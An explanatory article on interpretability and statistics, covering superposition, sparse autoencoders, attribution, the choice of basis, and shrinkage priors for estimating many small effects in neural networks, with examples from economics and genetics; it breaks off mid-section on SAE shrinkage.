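# Sparse or Dense: How Many Internal Features Drive a Neural Network's Behaviour, and How Attribution Estimates Small Effects

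## What "sparse" and "dense" mean inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of weights, which are set during training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The numbers inside the network for a particular input are called its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does in terms of its activations and weights.

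One way to explain a network's output is to list internal parts and how much each contributes to it. Researchers call such an explanation sparse if a handful of parts accounts for nearly everything, and dense if thousands of parts each contribute a little. A person can read and check a list of five causes, but needs statistics to make sense of five thousand small ones. The two words have several meanings in the literature, and a network can be sparse in one sense and dense in another. The length of the list also depends on which parts the researcher chose to list.

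### Neurons and features

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Attention layers add information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add the results of computation on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits, which are scores for every token that might come next.

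A neuron is a single number inside an MLP, just after the nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Interpretability would be easier if every neuron stood for one property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this ideal for an image classifier, with one neuron for the colour red and another for a dog's snout, and reports that some neurons in real networks fit it. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

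Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which may or may not line up with a neuron. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to vector is a weighted sum. Usage varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit among the things different authors call features. "Component" is a safer word for any internal part whose effect someone measures, because it leaves open whether the part means anything.

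### Superposition

A three-dimensional space holds only three perpendicular directions, but a space of several thousand dimensions holds a vast number of directions that are almost perpendicular. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

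Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces this arrangement on its own by building networks small enough that they knew every feature in advance. The input is a list, x, of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector of m numbers, h = Wx, and then computes a reconstruction, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

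The network had 5 dimensions to store 20 features of declining importance. When the inputs were dense, it gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the inputs grew sparser, it stored more than five features, starting with the less important ones, and at first it packed them in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU stored no more than five features at any sparsity.

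The smallest case, with two equally important features, a single dimension and constants of zero, shows why. The network can store the first feature and drop the second. Its average error is then (1 − S)/3, because the second feature is active with probability 1 − S and its squared value averages 1/3. Or it can store the difference x₁ − x₂, so that positive values represent the first feature and negative values the second. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false signal and the network rebuilds the input perfectly. Errors arise only when both are active, and the average error is (1 − S)²/3. At S = 0.9, the error is 0.033 for dropping a feature and 0.0033 for superposition. On fully dense inputs the two errors are equal, and nonzero constants in b then make dropping better, since the network can output the average of a feature it has not stored. Elhage and colleagues varied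 both the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, and found that the best arrangement switches abruptly from one to the other.

In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), networks dropped most features when S was 0.7 or lower and represented all of them, with negligible interference, when it was 0.98 or higher. Frequency also affects which features share directions. A common feature interferes with others on more inputs, so the same overlap does more harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore predicts that common and important features will get directions with less overlap.

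The amount of superposition in a network depends on its training settings as well as on how sparse its inputs are. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, held the feature frequencies fixed and varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. With 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions under strong decay, and nearly all 1,000 under low or negative decay.

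Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far any of this applies to large models. Liu and colleagues report strong superposition in four families of open language models. Part of that is almost unavoidable, because a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens has to fit into a few thousand dimensions at most. We can't make the same comparison for more abstract features, because nobody knows how many a language model has.

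### Sparse autoencoders, ablation and attribution

If a layer stores its features in superposition, looking at individual neurons will not isolate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the computation in two steps. The encoder computes s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc), where x is the activation vector, φ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and s has many more entries than x. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec, which should be close to x. Each entry of s is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. For a vector of 1,000 numbers, an SAE might have 32,000 latents, of which perhaps 32 are active on any one token. Whether a given latent corresponds to a feature that the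 network itself uses is an open question.

The direct way to measure the effect of a neuron or a latent is ablation, which means replacing its value with zero, its average, or its value on a different input, and seeing how the output changes. Running the network again for every component takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the change instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for subject-verb agreement. The outcome is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, for instance "are" minus "is" after "The parents". A component's attribution score is the difference between its values on "The parents" and on "The parent", multiplied by the rate at which the outcome changes with that value. If the value differs by 2 and the outcome rises by 0.3 per unit, the score is 0.6.

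### Three kinds of sparsity

Activation sparsity means that each feature is active on few inputs. For example, a feature for Arabic script is inactive on most English text. Many features can still be active at once if the network has enough of them. With 100,000 features, each active on 0.1% of tokens, an average token has 100 active features.

Effect sparsity means that a few components account for most of a given output. It is a property of a particular output or task, so a network may show it on one prompt but not another.

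Connection sparsity means that few of the weights between components matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) enforces it by training models in which most weights are zero. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their blocks on each token, are also often called "sparse", but almost all of their weights are nonzero, so they are dense in this sense.

None of the three implies another. A component can be active on every input and still be one of only three that matter, and something close to this happens in real models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B with about 40,000 activations contains at most four enormous ones. These are up to about 10,000 times the median, and their values barely change from one input to the next. Setting those four to zero cut average accuracy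 on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting four mid-sized activations to zero did not reduce it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports a handful of such coordinates in every model examined so far.

The same experiment shows that a component's measured importance can depend on the value that replaces it during ablation. When Sun and colleagues set the four activations to their average values instead of zero, accuracy stayed at 68.94%. Ablation to zero tests whether the network needs a component at all, while ablation to the mean tests whether the network needs it to vary. These four activations would therefore top a list of important components based on zero ablation but drop off the list if it were based on mean ablation.

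Even when few features are active on each token, an output can have many causes. Suppose an SAE at each of 30 layers has 32 active latents per token. A prompt of 100 tokens then contains 96,000 active latents, any of which might slightly affect the final answer. A feature that appears only once in a million tokens can also feed thousands of later components through weak connections when it appears. Farnik and colleagues point out that with ordinary SAEs on the two sides of an MLP, few latents are active at the input and output, yet the graph of dependencies between them is dense. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* therefore has separate settings for the number of active latents per token and the average number of connections per latent.

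Sparse connections can still produce dense effects. In a tree where each unit adds up only ten others, the output after four levels depends equally on 10,000 inputs.

### The cumulative effect curve

Effect sparsity is a matter of degree, and a curve describes it better than a yes or no. Measure the effect of every component on one output, sort the effects by absolute size, and plot the share of the total that the largest k components carry:

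C(k) = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₖ|) / (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_N|), with |e₁| ≥ |e₂| ≥ … ≥ |e_N|.

An output of 5 can come from 5 components that each contribute 1 (the sparse case) or from 5,000 components that each contribute 0.001 (the dense case). The top five components account for 100% of the output in the sparse case and 0.1% in the dense case. Explaining 90% of the output takes 5 components in the sparse case and 4,500 in the dense case.

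| | 5 effects of 1 | 5,000 effects of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the top 5 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Components needed for 90% | 5 | 4,500 |

Real effects may not match either column. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found that the connections of a one-layer transformer had a continuum of effect sizes, with no clean split between connections that work and those that do not. The researcher therefore has to choose where to put any cut-off.

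Shares of the absolute sum are harder to interpret when effects have different signs. Adding 5,000 effects of 0.001, half positive and half negative, to the five effects of 1 doubles the sum of absolute effects to 10 and cuts the top five's share to 50%. Yet the small effects cancel exactly, so the five large ones still explain the whole net output. Small effects dominate an output only if most of them have the same sign. With random signs, 5,000 effects of 0.001 typically add up to a total of about 0.07 in magnitude.

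The curve also depends on whether it describes one input or an average over many. If each of 1,000 inputs is driven entirely by a different latent, the behaviour is sparse on each input. But averaged over all the inputs, each latent carries only 0.1% of the effect, so the behaviour looks dense.

### The choice of basis

All of these counts depend on the basis, the set of units used to describe the network. For example, if an activation is (1, 0) and the output weights are also (1, 0), the first coordinate contributes 1 to the output and the second contributes nothing. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the activation and the weights both become (0.71, 0.71), so each coordinate contributes 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The network is the same and its output is still 1, but the top coordinate's share has fallen from 100% to 50%. In 10,000 dimensions, a suitable rotation would spread the same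 single cause over 10,000 equal contributions.

Rotation can also make neurons look polysemantic without any superposition. Two features that lie at 45 degrees to two neurons each activate both neurons, even though each feature has its own dimension.

Some parts of a network have coordinates that are arbitrary in this way. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the next set of weights, and get an identical model with different coordinates. An MLP's neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which singles out those axes as what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

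Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits, meaning subsets of components that preserve a behaviour when everything outside them is set to its average. On the same four agreement tasks, circuits made of MLP activations (the values just after the nonlinear function) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs (the values one matrix multiplication later). They hypothesize that this is because the activations form a privileged basis and the outputs do not.

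SAEs have the same problem, because researchers choose the size of the learned list. An example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) has two inputs, a cat with the features "pet" and "cat" and a dog with the features "pet" and "dog". A list with one latent can only give both animals the same blurred description. A list with two latents, "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", describes each animal exactly with one active latent, but has no latent for what they share. A list with three latents has a separate one for "pet", and each animal then needs two active latents. This longer list is closer to the true features, but its descriptions are less sparse if we simply count active latents. More generally, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats the choice between layers, neurons and arbitrary directions as a trade-off between how fine the units are and how many there are to search.

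### Can a list of features describe the whole computation?

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network looks dense in the neuron basis largely because it compresses many features into fewer neurons. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the larger network, each feature would have its own neuron and would not interfere with the others. If this is right, a sparse description exists, and the task is to find the basis that reveals it.

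This claim is often accompanied by a stronger one, the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that every intermediate quantity in a network's computation is a direction with a single meaning a person could understand. A long enough catalogue of features would then describe the entire computation. Critics accept that many meaningful directions exist, for which the evidence is good, but deny that this makes the catalogue complete. For example, a program may contain a loop counter, which does a definite job but matches no property of the input or output. A chess program may rank one move above another because of a deep search, in which case no single internal variable contains the reason. A longer catalogue is also not necessarily better. If a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, a large SAE may instead learn a latent for each of the nine coloured shapes. In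 the limit, it could devote one latent to every example in its data, which would reproduce the data without explaining anything.

These objections are most serious for plans that require a complete inventory of features, such as certifying a model as safe by checking all of them. They matter much less when searching for one particular feature, because that search can succeed even if large parts of the computation can't be reduced to a list of features.

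A more modest view is that a network has no single degree of sparsity, and that the answer varies with the basis and the behaviour. The rotation example and the hundredfold gap in Llama both support this view. Yet dependence on the basis does not make the answer arbitrary. Farnik and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs, under a penalty that favours few connections, on a trained language model and on a copy with randomised weights. The connections were much sparser for the trained model. They describe the finding as preliminary, but they used the same method both times, so the method alone cannot explain the difference.

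## Estimating many effects under a sparse or a dense prior

Researchers can't observe a component's effect on an output directly, so they have to estimate it. Ablating the component on a few hundred prompts gives an estimate of its average effect, and another few hundred prompts would give a somewhat different one. If most effects are small, this noise can be larger than the effects themselves. Whether researchers conclude that an output has five causes or five thousand then depends heavily on their prior, which is the assumption they make, before seeing the data, about how large effects tend to be.

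Statisticians study the problem in a simple form called the normal means model. There are N unknown effects, θ₁ to θ_N, and one noisy measurement of each:

yᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

The noise terms εᵢ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so one unit is one standard error. The obvious estimate of θᵢ is yᵢ. It is right on average, but its expected squared error is 1 however small the effect is, which adds up to 1,000 over 1,000 effects. Shrinkage, which means pulling the estimates towards zero, can greatly reduce this total, and the prior determines how much to shrink each estimate.

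### What each prior does to an estimate

Suppose first that the effects follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution around zero with variance τ². Bayes' rule combines this prior with the measurement to give a posterior distribution for θ, and the mean of that distribution is

θ̂ = τ² / (τ² + 1) × y.

Every measurement shrinks by the same proportion, so no estimate reaches zero. If τ² is 0.25, the factor is 0.2, so a measurement of 5 becomes 1 and a measurement of 1 becomes 0.2. Ridge regression minimises (y − θ)² + λθ², which gives y / (1 + λ). This is the same estimate when λ = 1/τ².

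A Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|θ|/b), has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The most probable θ under this prior minimises (y − θ)² + λ|θ|, where λ = 2/b. For positive θ, the slope of this expression is −2(y − θ) + λ, which is zero at θ = y − λ/2. If y lies between 0 and λ/2, that solution would be negative, so the minimum is at θ = 0. The same argument applies to negative y with the signs reversed. This rule, called soft thresholding, moves every measurement towards zero by λ/2 and sets those that would cross zero to exactly zero. It is the lasso applied to one effect at a time, and many researchers train SAEs with the same L1 penalty.

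The lasso estimates some effects as exactly zero because it reports the most probable value under a Laplace prior. The posterior mean under the same prior is zero only when the measurement y is zero, and the prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero. A lasso estimate of zero therefore shows that the measurement fell below a cut-off, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent.

A spike-and-slab prior does allow true zeros. With probability q the effect comes from a normal distribution with variance τ² (the slab), and otherwise it is exactly zero (the spike). The posterior mean is the Gaussian answer multiplied by the probability that the effect is nonzero:

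θ̂ = P(θ ≠ 0 | y) × τ² / (τ² + 1) × y

P(θ ≠ 0 | y) = q·N(y; τ² + 1) / [q·N(y; τ² + 1) + (1 − q)·N(y; 1)]

Here N(y; v) is the height at y of a normal curve with mean 0 and variance v. If q = 0.01 and τ² = 25, an effect measured at 3 has only a 13% probability of being nonzero, because 99% of effects are zero and some of them produce a 3 by chance. For a measurement of 5, the probability is 99.7%.

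| Measurement | Gaussian prior (variance 0.25) | Laplace prior (threshold 2) | Spike-and-slab prior (q = 0.01, slab variance 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4.79 |

The horseshoe prior behaves much like a spike-and-slab without using exact zeros. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) gives a form for network weights in which each weight comes from a normal distribution with variance τ²λⱼ². All the weights share the scale τ, while λⱼ belongs to a single weight or a group of them. Both scales follow a half-Cauchy distribution, which puts much of its probability near zero but has a very long tail. For given scales, and noise of variance 1, the shrinkage factor is τ²λⱼ² / (τ²λⱼ² + 1). When τ is 1, the prior distribution of this factor is concentrated near 0 and near 1, and its U-shaped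 curve gives the prior its name. Small values therefore shrink strongly towards zero, while large ones stay almost unchanged. Arnstad and colleagues consider it a drawback that the weights that escape shrinkage get very little regularisation.

### Two worlds with the same total effect

Suppose two worlds each have 1,000 effects. In the sparse world, ten effects equal 5 and the other 990 are zero. In the dense world, all 1,000 equal 0.5. The sum of squared effects is 250 in both.

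Multiplying every measurement by a constant c leaves a bias of (1 − c)θ in each estimate and noise with variance c². The expected total squared error is therefore (1 − c)² × 250 + c² × 1,000. It is smallest at c = 0.2, where it equals 160 + 40 = 200. This formula depends on the effects only through the sum of their squares, which is 250 in both worlds, so the minimum error is also the same in both.

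Thresholding has very different effects under a sparse prior and a dense one. Hard thresholding keeps a measurement unchanged if its absolute value exceeds a cut-off and otherwise sets it to zero. A standard cut-off for 1,000 measurements is √(2 ln 1,000), or 3.72, which noise alone exceeds about once in 5,000 measurements.

| Estimator | Sparse world | Dense world |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 1,000 | 1,000 |
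| Zero for every effect | 250 | 250 |
| Multiply by 0.2 | 200 | 200 |
| Soft threshold at 2 | 61 | 247 |
| Hard threshold at 3.72 | 35 | 258 |

In the sparse world, the 990 zeros contribute only about 3 to the hard threshold's error of 35. Most of the rest comes from real effects that noise pushes below the cut-off. This happens to about one of the ten, and each miss adds 25 to the error. In the dense world, the same rule is worse than estimating every effect as zero, because it discards nearly all of them and the few measurements that pass the cut-off are gross overestimates. Soft thresholds hardly help either, since none brings the dense world's error below about 247.

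Yet the combined effect in the dense world is easy to detect, even though each effect is only half the standard error of its measurement. The 1,000 measurements have an expected sum of 500, and the standard error of the sum is √1,000, or about 32, so the total is about 16 standard errors from zero. In the sparse world the expected sum is only 50, or 1.6 standard errors, so a test based on the sum would usually miss effects that are easy to detect with the threshold.

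The sum detects the small effects only because they all have the same sign. If half of them were −0.5, the expected sum would be zero. The sum of squares would still detect them, because its average doesn't depend on their signs. It averages 1,000 under pure noise, with a standard deviation of about 45, and 1,250 in both the dense and the sparse worlds. A researcher can therefore use it to establish that effects exist and estimate their combined strength, but not to tell whether there are ten of them or a thousand.

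### Estimating the prior from the data

The factor of 0.2 depends on the sum of squared effects, which nobody knows in advance. The James–Stein estimator replaces it with a quantity that the measurements supply:

θ̂ᵢ = (1 − (N − 2) / Σy²) × yᵢ

With N = 1,000 and Σy² near its expected value of 1,250, the factor is 1 − 998/1,250, or about 0.20. The expected total error is at most 202, so estimating the factor adds almost no error. With three or more effects, this rule has a lower expected total error than the raw measurements, whatever the true effects are.

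The guarantee covers the total error, not the error in each estimate. In the sparse world, shrinkage turns an effect of 5 into an estimate of about 1, which raises the expected squared error from 1 to 16. The total still falls, because shrinkage reduces the error on the 990 zero effects by more than it adds on the large ones. But proportional shrinkage is a poor choice for a researcher looking for the few strong components.

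The value that the rule shrinks towards also matters. With four or more effects, a version that shrinks towards the average measurement has the same guarantee. In the dense world, where every effect is 0.5, this version would cut the total error from 200 to about 3. If the effects had mixed signs, the average would be close to zero and the advantage over shrinking towards zero would disappear.

James–Stein is the simplest case of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from all the measurements and then applies it to each one. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) describes this as "borrowing strength" across observations, with the data determining the amount of shrinkage. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, distinguish two strategies. One fits a prior by maximum likelihood and computes posterior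 means from it. The other avoids estimating the prior by using Tweedie's formula, θ̂ = y + the slope of log f at y, where f is the density of the measurements. Adusumilli and colleagues prove that the first strategy stays valid when experimenters use interim results to decide when to stop, while the second can become biased. Someone who runs extra prompts only on the components that look interesting is similarly using interim results to decide how much data to collect.

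The geneticist and statistician Matthew Stephens developed a flexible version called adaptive shrinkage. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, assumes that the effects follow a distribution with a single peak at zero, and builds it from a spike at zero plus many normal distributions centred on zero, with fixed widths from very narrow to very wide. The procedure has two steps:

1. Find the mixture weights that best explain all the measurements together.
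2. Use the resulting mixture as the prior for each effect, and compute its posterior distribution.

If the data come from a few large effects among many zeros, the fit puts most of its weight on the spike and a little on a wide component, and the estimates resemble those from a spike-and-slab prior. If there are many moderate effects, the fit puts the weight on narrow components and the estimates shrink more evenly. The method uses each estimate's standard error, so imprecise measurements count for less. Stephens defends the assumption of a single peak by adapting a remark of the statistician John Tukey to say that "large effects are rare, whereas small effects abound."

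Adaptive shrinkage slightly favours sparse over dense. Stephens adds a penalty that favours the largest share of exact zeros that fits the data, because underestimating that share would make discoveries look more reliable than they are. The method also assumes that measurements are independent, which will often be false for effects measured on the same prompts. Stephens names this among the assumptions that are hardest to relax.

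Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, tested shrinkage on a problem close to attribution. Elastic weight consolidation protects a network's old skills as it learns new tasks by holding each weight in place according to its estimated importance. It estimates importance by averaging squared gradients over a sample of inputs. On a sequence of 20 image tasks, shrinking these estimates towards their mean raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points when they came from 10 samples but lowered it by 0.4 points when they came from 1,000, as one would expect if shrinkage helps by removing noise.

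A standard empirical Bayes rule did poorly in the same experiments, probably because, as Aryal explains, the noise in an average of squared gradients grows with the average itself. The rule shrinks noisy estimates most, so it lowers the estimates for the most important weights and barely changes those for the least important. Shrinking the logarithms of the estimates might avoid this, though Aryal did not test it. The same problem could affect any attribution score whose noise grows with its size.

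### The bet on sparsity

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives the best-known argument for assuming sparsity, which it calls the "bet on sparsity". If the truth is sparse, methods with an L1 penalty can estimate it efficiently. If the truth is dense, no method can recover it without a large amount of data per parameter. When data are limited, a researcher may as well use an L1 penalty, because the sparse case is the only one in which any method works.

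The hard threshold's expected error is 165 lower than linear shrinkage's in the sparse world and 58 higher in the dense one, so the bet on sparsity is favourable if both worlds are equally likely. The claim about dense truths also holds up fairly well. In a dense world with mixed signs, a statistician who knew that every effect was either +0.5 or −0.5, but not which, would still have an expected error of about 199.

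The bet looks less attractive to someone who doesn't need a separate estimate of every effect. Gelman, in *Andrew Gelman's contribution to the discussion of "Statistical exploration of the manifold hypothesis"*, compares it to Pascal's wager. He argues that in a field such as social science, where no coefficient is exactly zero, the underlying model is a continuous mix of effects, so failing to recover a discrete list of causes doesn't matter because no such list exists. He expects chemistry to be different, because a substance can really have a few key compounds.

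Gelman still uses sparse models because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable than larger models, whose results can depend on the details of the prior. He does not think they are needed to prevent overfitting, because strong shrinkage also prevents it. In a discussion under an earlier blog post, he distinguishes between what he thinks the world is like and what he thinks estimates should look like. A short list of causes can be a useful summary of a dense reality, as long as readers don't take its length as a measure of how many causes there are.

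One reader in that discussion replied that many effects in a dense world would be close enough to zero to treat as zero. This is often harmless for a single effect, but doing it to every effect in the dense world above would discard a total of 500, ten times the total in the sparse world.

### The illusion of sparsity

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested whether the data in six well-known prediction problems favour sparse or dense models. They used a regression with a spike-and-slab prior on the coefficients, and estimated both q, the probability that a predictor matters at all, and the variance of the slab, which controls how strongly the coefficients of included predictors are shrunk. Estimating the two separately is important because a model that cannot shrink coefficients can limit overfitting only by dropping predictors, so its results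 would be sparse almost by construction.

| Quantity to predict | Possible predictors | Observations | Estimate of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production, monthly growth | 130 | 659 | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Economic growth across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | Favours including all |
| US stock market return above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | Peaks at 1, but the data are barely informative |
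| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very close to 0 |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | Favours including all |

Only the murder-rate data clearly favour a sparse model, and only those data identify particular predictors. The square of income appears in 65% of the models that Giannone and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the next predictor in about 10%, and all the others much more rarely. For industrial production, a q of 0.23 suggests about 30 predictors out of 130, but the data do not identify which 30. Many different sets do about equally well, and no predictor is consistently left out. Picking one short list and ignoring the others creates the "illusion of sparsity".

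In most of the datasets, a high q went with a small slab variance. A model with many predictors can fit well if it shrinks them all strongly, while one with few predictors needs less shrinkage. Selection and shrinkage are therefore partial substitutes, and a method that only selects will tend to find sparsity. Giannone and colleagues also report that in all six applications, their model predicted new data better than sparse models did.

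They tested the method on artificial data with 100 predictors and 200 observations, where 5, 10 or all 100 of the coefficients were nonzero. A lasso with a standard theoretical penalty estimated the number of nonzero coefficients reasonably well only when there were few of them and the predictors explained much of the outcome. When all 100 were nonzero, it greatly overstated the sparsity, because it sets small coefficients to zero individually even when they predict a good deal together. The spike-and-slab model usually came close to the truth. But when the predictors explained only 5% of the variance, its estimates of q also clustered near zero, so even a method that allows for both sparse and dense models can mistake a dense one for a sparse one when the data are weak.

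A sparse model may also look dense if its few real causes correlate strongly with many irrelevant predictors, because a combination of those predictors can stand in for the causes. Giannone and colleagues also stress that all their answers refer to the original predictors. One can always construct a rotated set of predictors after the fact in which the model is sparse, so asking whether a model is sparse or dense makes sense only for a basis chosen in advance. The same applies to neurons and SAE latents.

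The lasso can perform poorly because the effects are weak, so its poor results do not prove that the truth is dense. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, study regressions in which the combined strength of all the predictors is small. They show that a well-tuned ridge regression still predicts better than a model with every coefficient at zero, while the lasso can do no better than that model. The lasso's errors in this setting come more from including irrelevant predictors than from missing relevant ones.

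On an extended version of the stock market data in the table, ridge explained 0.8% of the variance in new data. The lasso scored −12.19% and ordinary least squares −81.08%, both worse than predicting zero every year. In Shen and Xiu's simulations, the lasso clearly beat ridge when only 2% of coefficients were nonzero and the predictors together explained 5% of the variance. When the predictors explained 2%, neither method typically did better than predicting zero. Shen and Xiu conclude that weak signals are a more widespread problem than density in economic data, and offer this as a second explanation for the lasso's poor record there.

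### Estimating a mixture of strong and weak effects

Many real problems may combine a few strong effects with many weak ones. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals*, designed an estimator for this case. It writes each effect as a sum, θ = β + δ, where β belongs to a dense part and δ to a sparse part. It then minimises

(y − β − δ)² + λ₂β² + λ₁|δ|,

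so the dense part pays a ridge penalty and the sparse part pays a lasso penalty.

For a single effect, lava shrinks small measurements in proportion, as ridge does, and moves large ones towards zero by a fixed amount, as the lasso does. With both penalties set to 4, for example, it multiplies measurements up to 2.5 by 0.2 and subtracts 2 from larger ones, so 1 becomes 0.2 and 5 becomes 3. A refitted version, post-lava, leaves the large measurements unchanged. The better-known elastic net applies both penalties to the same coefficient, so it still sets small estimates to exactly zero, whereas lava gives zero only when the measurement is zero.

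In a third case, ten effects equal 5 and the other 990 equal 0.5. The best proportional shrinkage has an expected total error of about 332, and the hard threshold at 3.72 has an error of about 287. A post-lava rule that multiplies measurements below 3.72 by 0.2 and keeps the rest lowers the error to about 232.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show that, with ideally chosen penalties, lava predicts at least as well as both ridge and the lasso. In their simulations, where they used the data to choose the penalties, lava roughly matched the lasso on very sparse problems and ridge on dense ones. But lava estimates only the sum β + δ. This framework cannot recover the two parts separately, because a medium-sized effect could belong to either. Lava therefore predicts well but doesn't determine how many strong effects there are. Giannone and colleagues tried a related idea on their economic data, using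 a slab made of one wide and one narrow normal distribution, and got results similar to their earlier ones.

### Many small effects in human genetics

Genetics provides a measured example of dense effects that researchers first expected to be sparse. In 1999, a study of autism concluded that a large number of genetic locations must be involved, "perhaps ≥15", which was a strikingly high figure at the time. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) describes what much larger studies later found for height. The 697 locations that pass a strict significance test together explain 16% of the variation in height. All common variants together explain 86% of the expected heritability, the part of the variation that geneticists attribute to genes. Using Stephens's adaptive shrinkage, Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common variants have a nonzero association with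 height. Many of these are associated with height only because they sit close to a variant that matters and are inherited along with it, so the number of real causes is smaller, but still more than 100,000 by their estimate. The typical variant has an association of 0.14 mm, about a tenth of that of the typical significant variant. As a check, they compared the direction of each variant's effect in the main study with its direction in a separate group of people. The directions tended to agree even for variants that were far from significant in the main study. Like the sum in the dense world, this check pools evidence across many variants, none of which would be convincing alone.

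A trait with many causes may still have only a few direct ones. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2018), in *Trans effects on gene expression can drive omnigenic inheritance*, propose a model in which a trait depends directly on the activity of a limited number of core genes. All the other active genes affect the trait only by changing the activity of the core genes. Each indirect effect is tiny, but together they account for most of the heritability. The model fits the finding that about 70% of the inherited variation in a typical gene's activity comes from distant parts of the genome. If the model is right, the trait is sparse if we count only its direct causes but dense if we count them all. The same ambiguity arises in a neural network, where a few components may write directly to the output while thousands of earlier ones influence what they write.

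## How sparsity penalties shape the features an SAE finds

The loss that trains an SAE contains a sparse prior, so researchers who describe a network with SAE latents have adopted that prior before they measure any effects. The prior influences which latents exist, how strongly they activate and how many are active at once.

### The L1 penalty as a Laplace prior

The standard SAE of 2023 and early 2024 minimises the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors x:

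‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and f₁ to f_M are the activations of the latents, which the ReLU keeps at zero or above. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that training must fix the length of each latent's direction, usually at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

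The loss has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that x equals x̂ plus normal noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, and that each activation independently follows the density (1/b)·exp(−f/b), which is the positive half of a Laplace distribution. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the joint probability of x and the activations is

‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ²) + (f₁ + … + f_M) / b.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²/b. When σ² is 1, this is the same λ = 2/b as in the lasso. The activations that minimise the loss are therefore the most probable ones under a Laplace prior. (The encoder only approximates them, because it computes all the activations in one step and does not search for the best values on each input.)

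The prior treats the latents as independent, so knowing that one is active doesn't help predict which others are. Real features often occur together, and this mismatch causes several of the problems below.

### Shrinkage

Consider a single latent whose true value on some input is a. The SAE should choose the f that minimises

(a − f)² + λf.

As in soft thresholding, the solution is f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true value of 5 becomes 4.5 and a true value of 0.4 becomes zero. This bias is called shrinkage or feature suppression.

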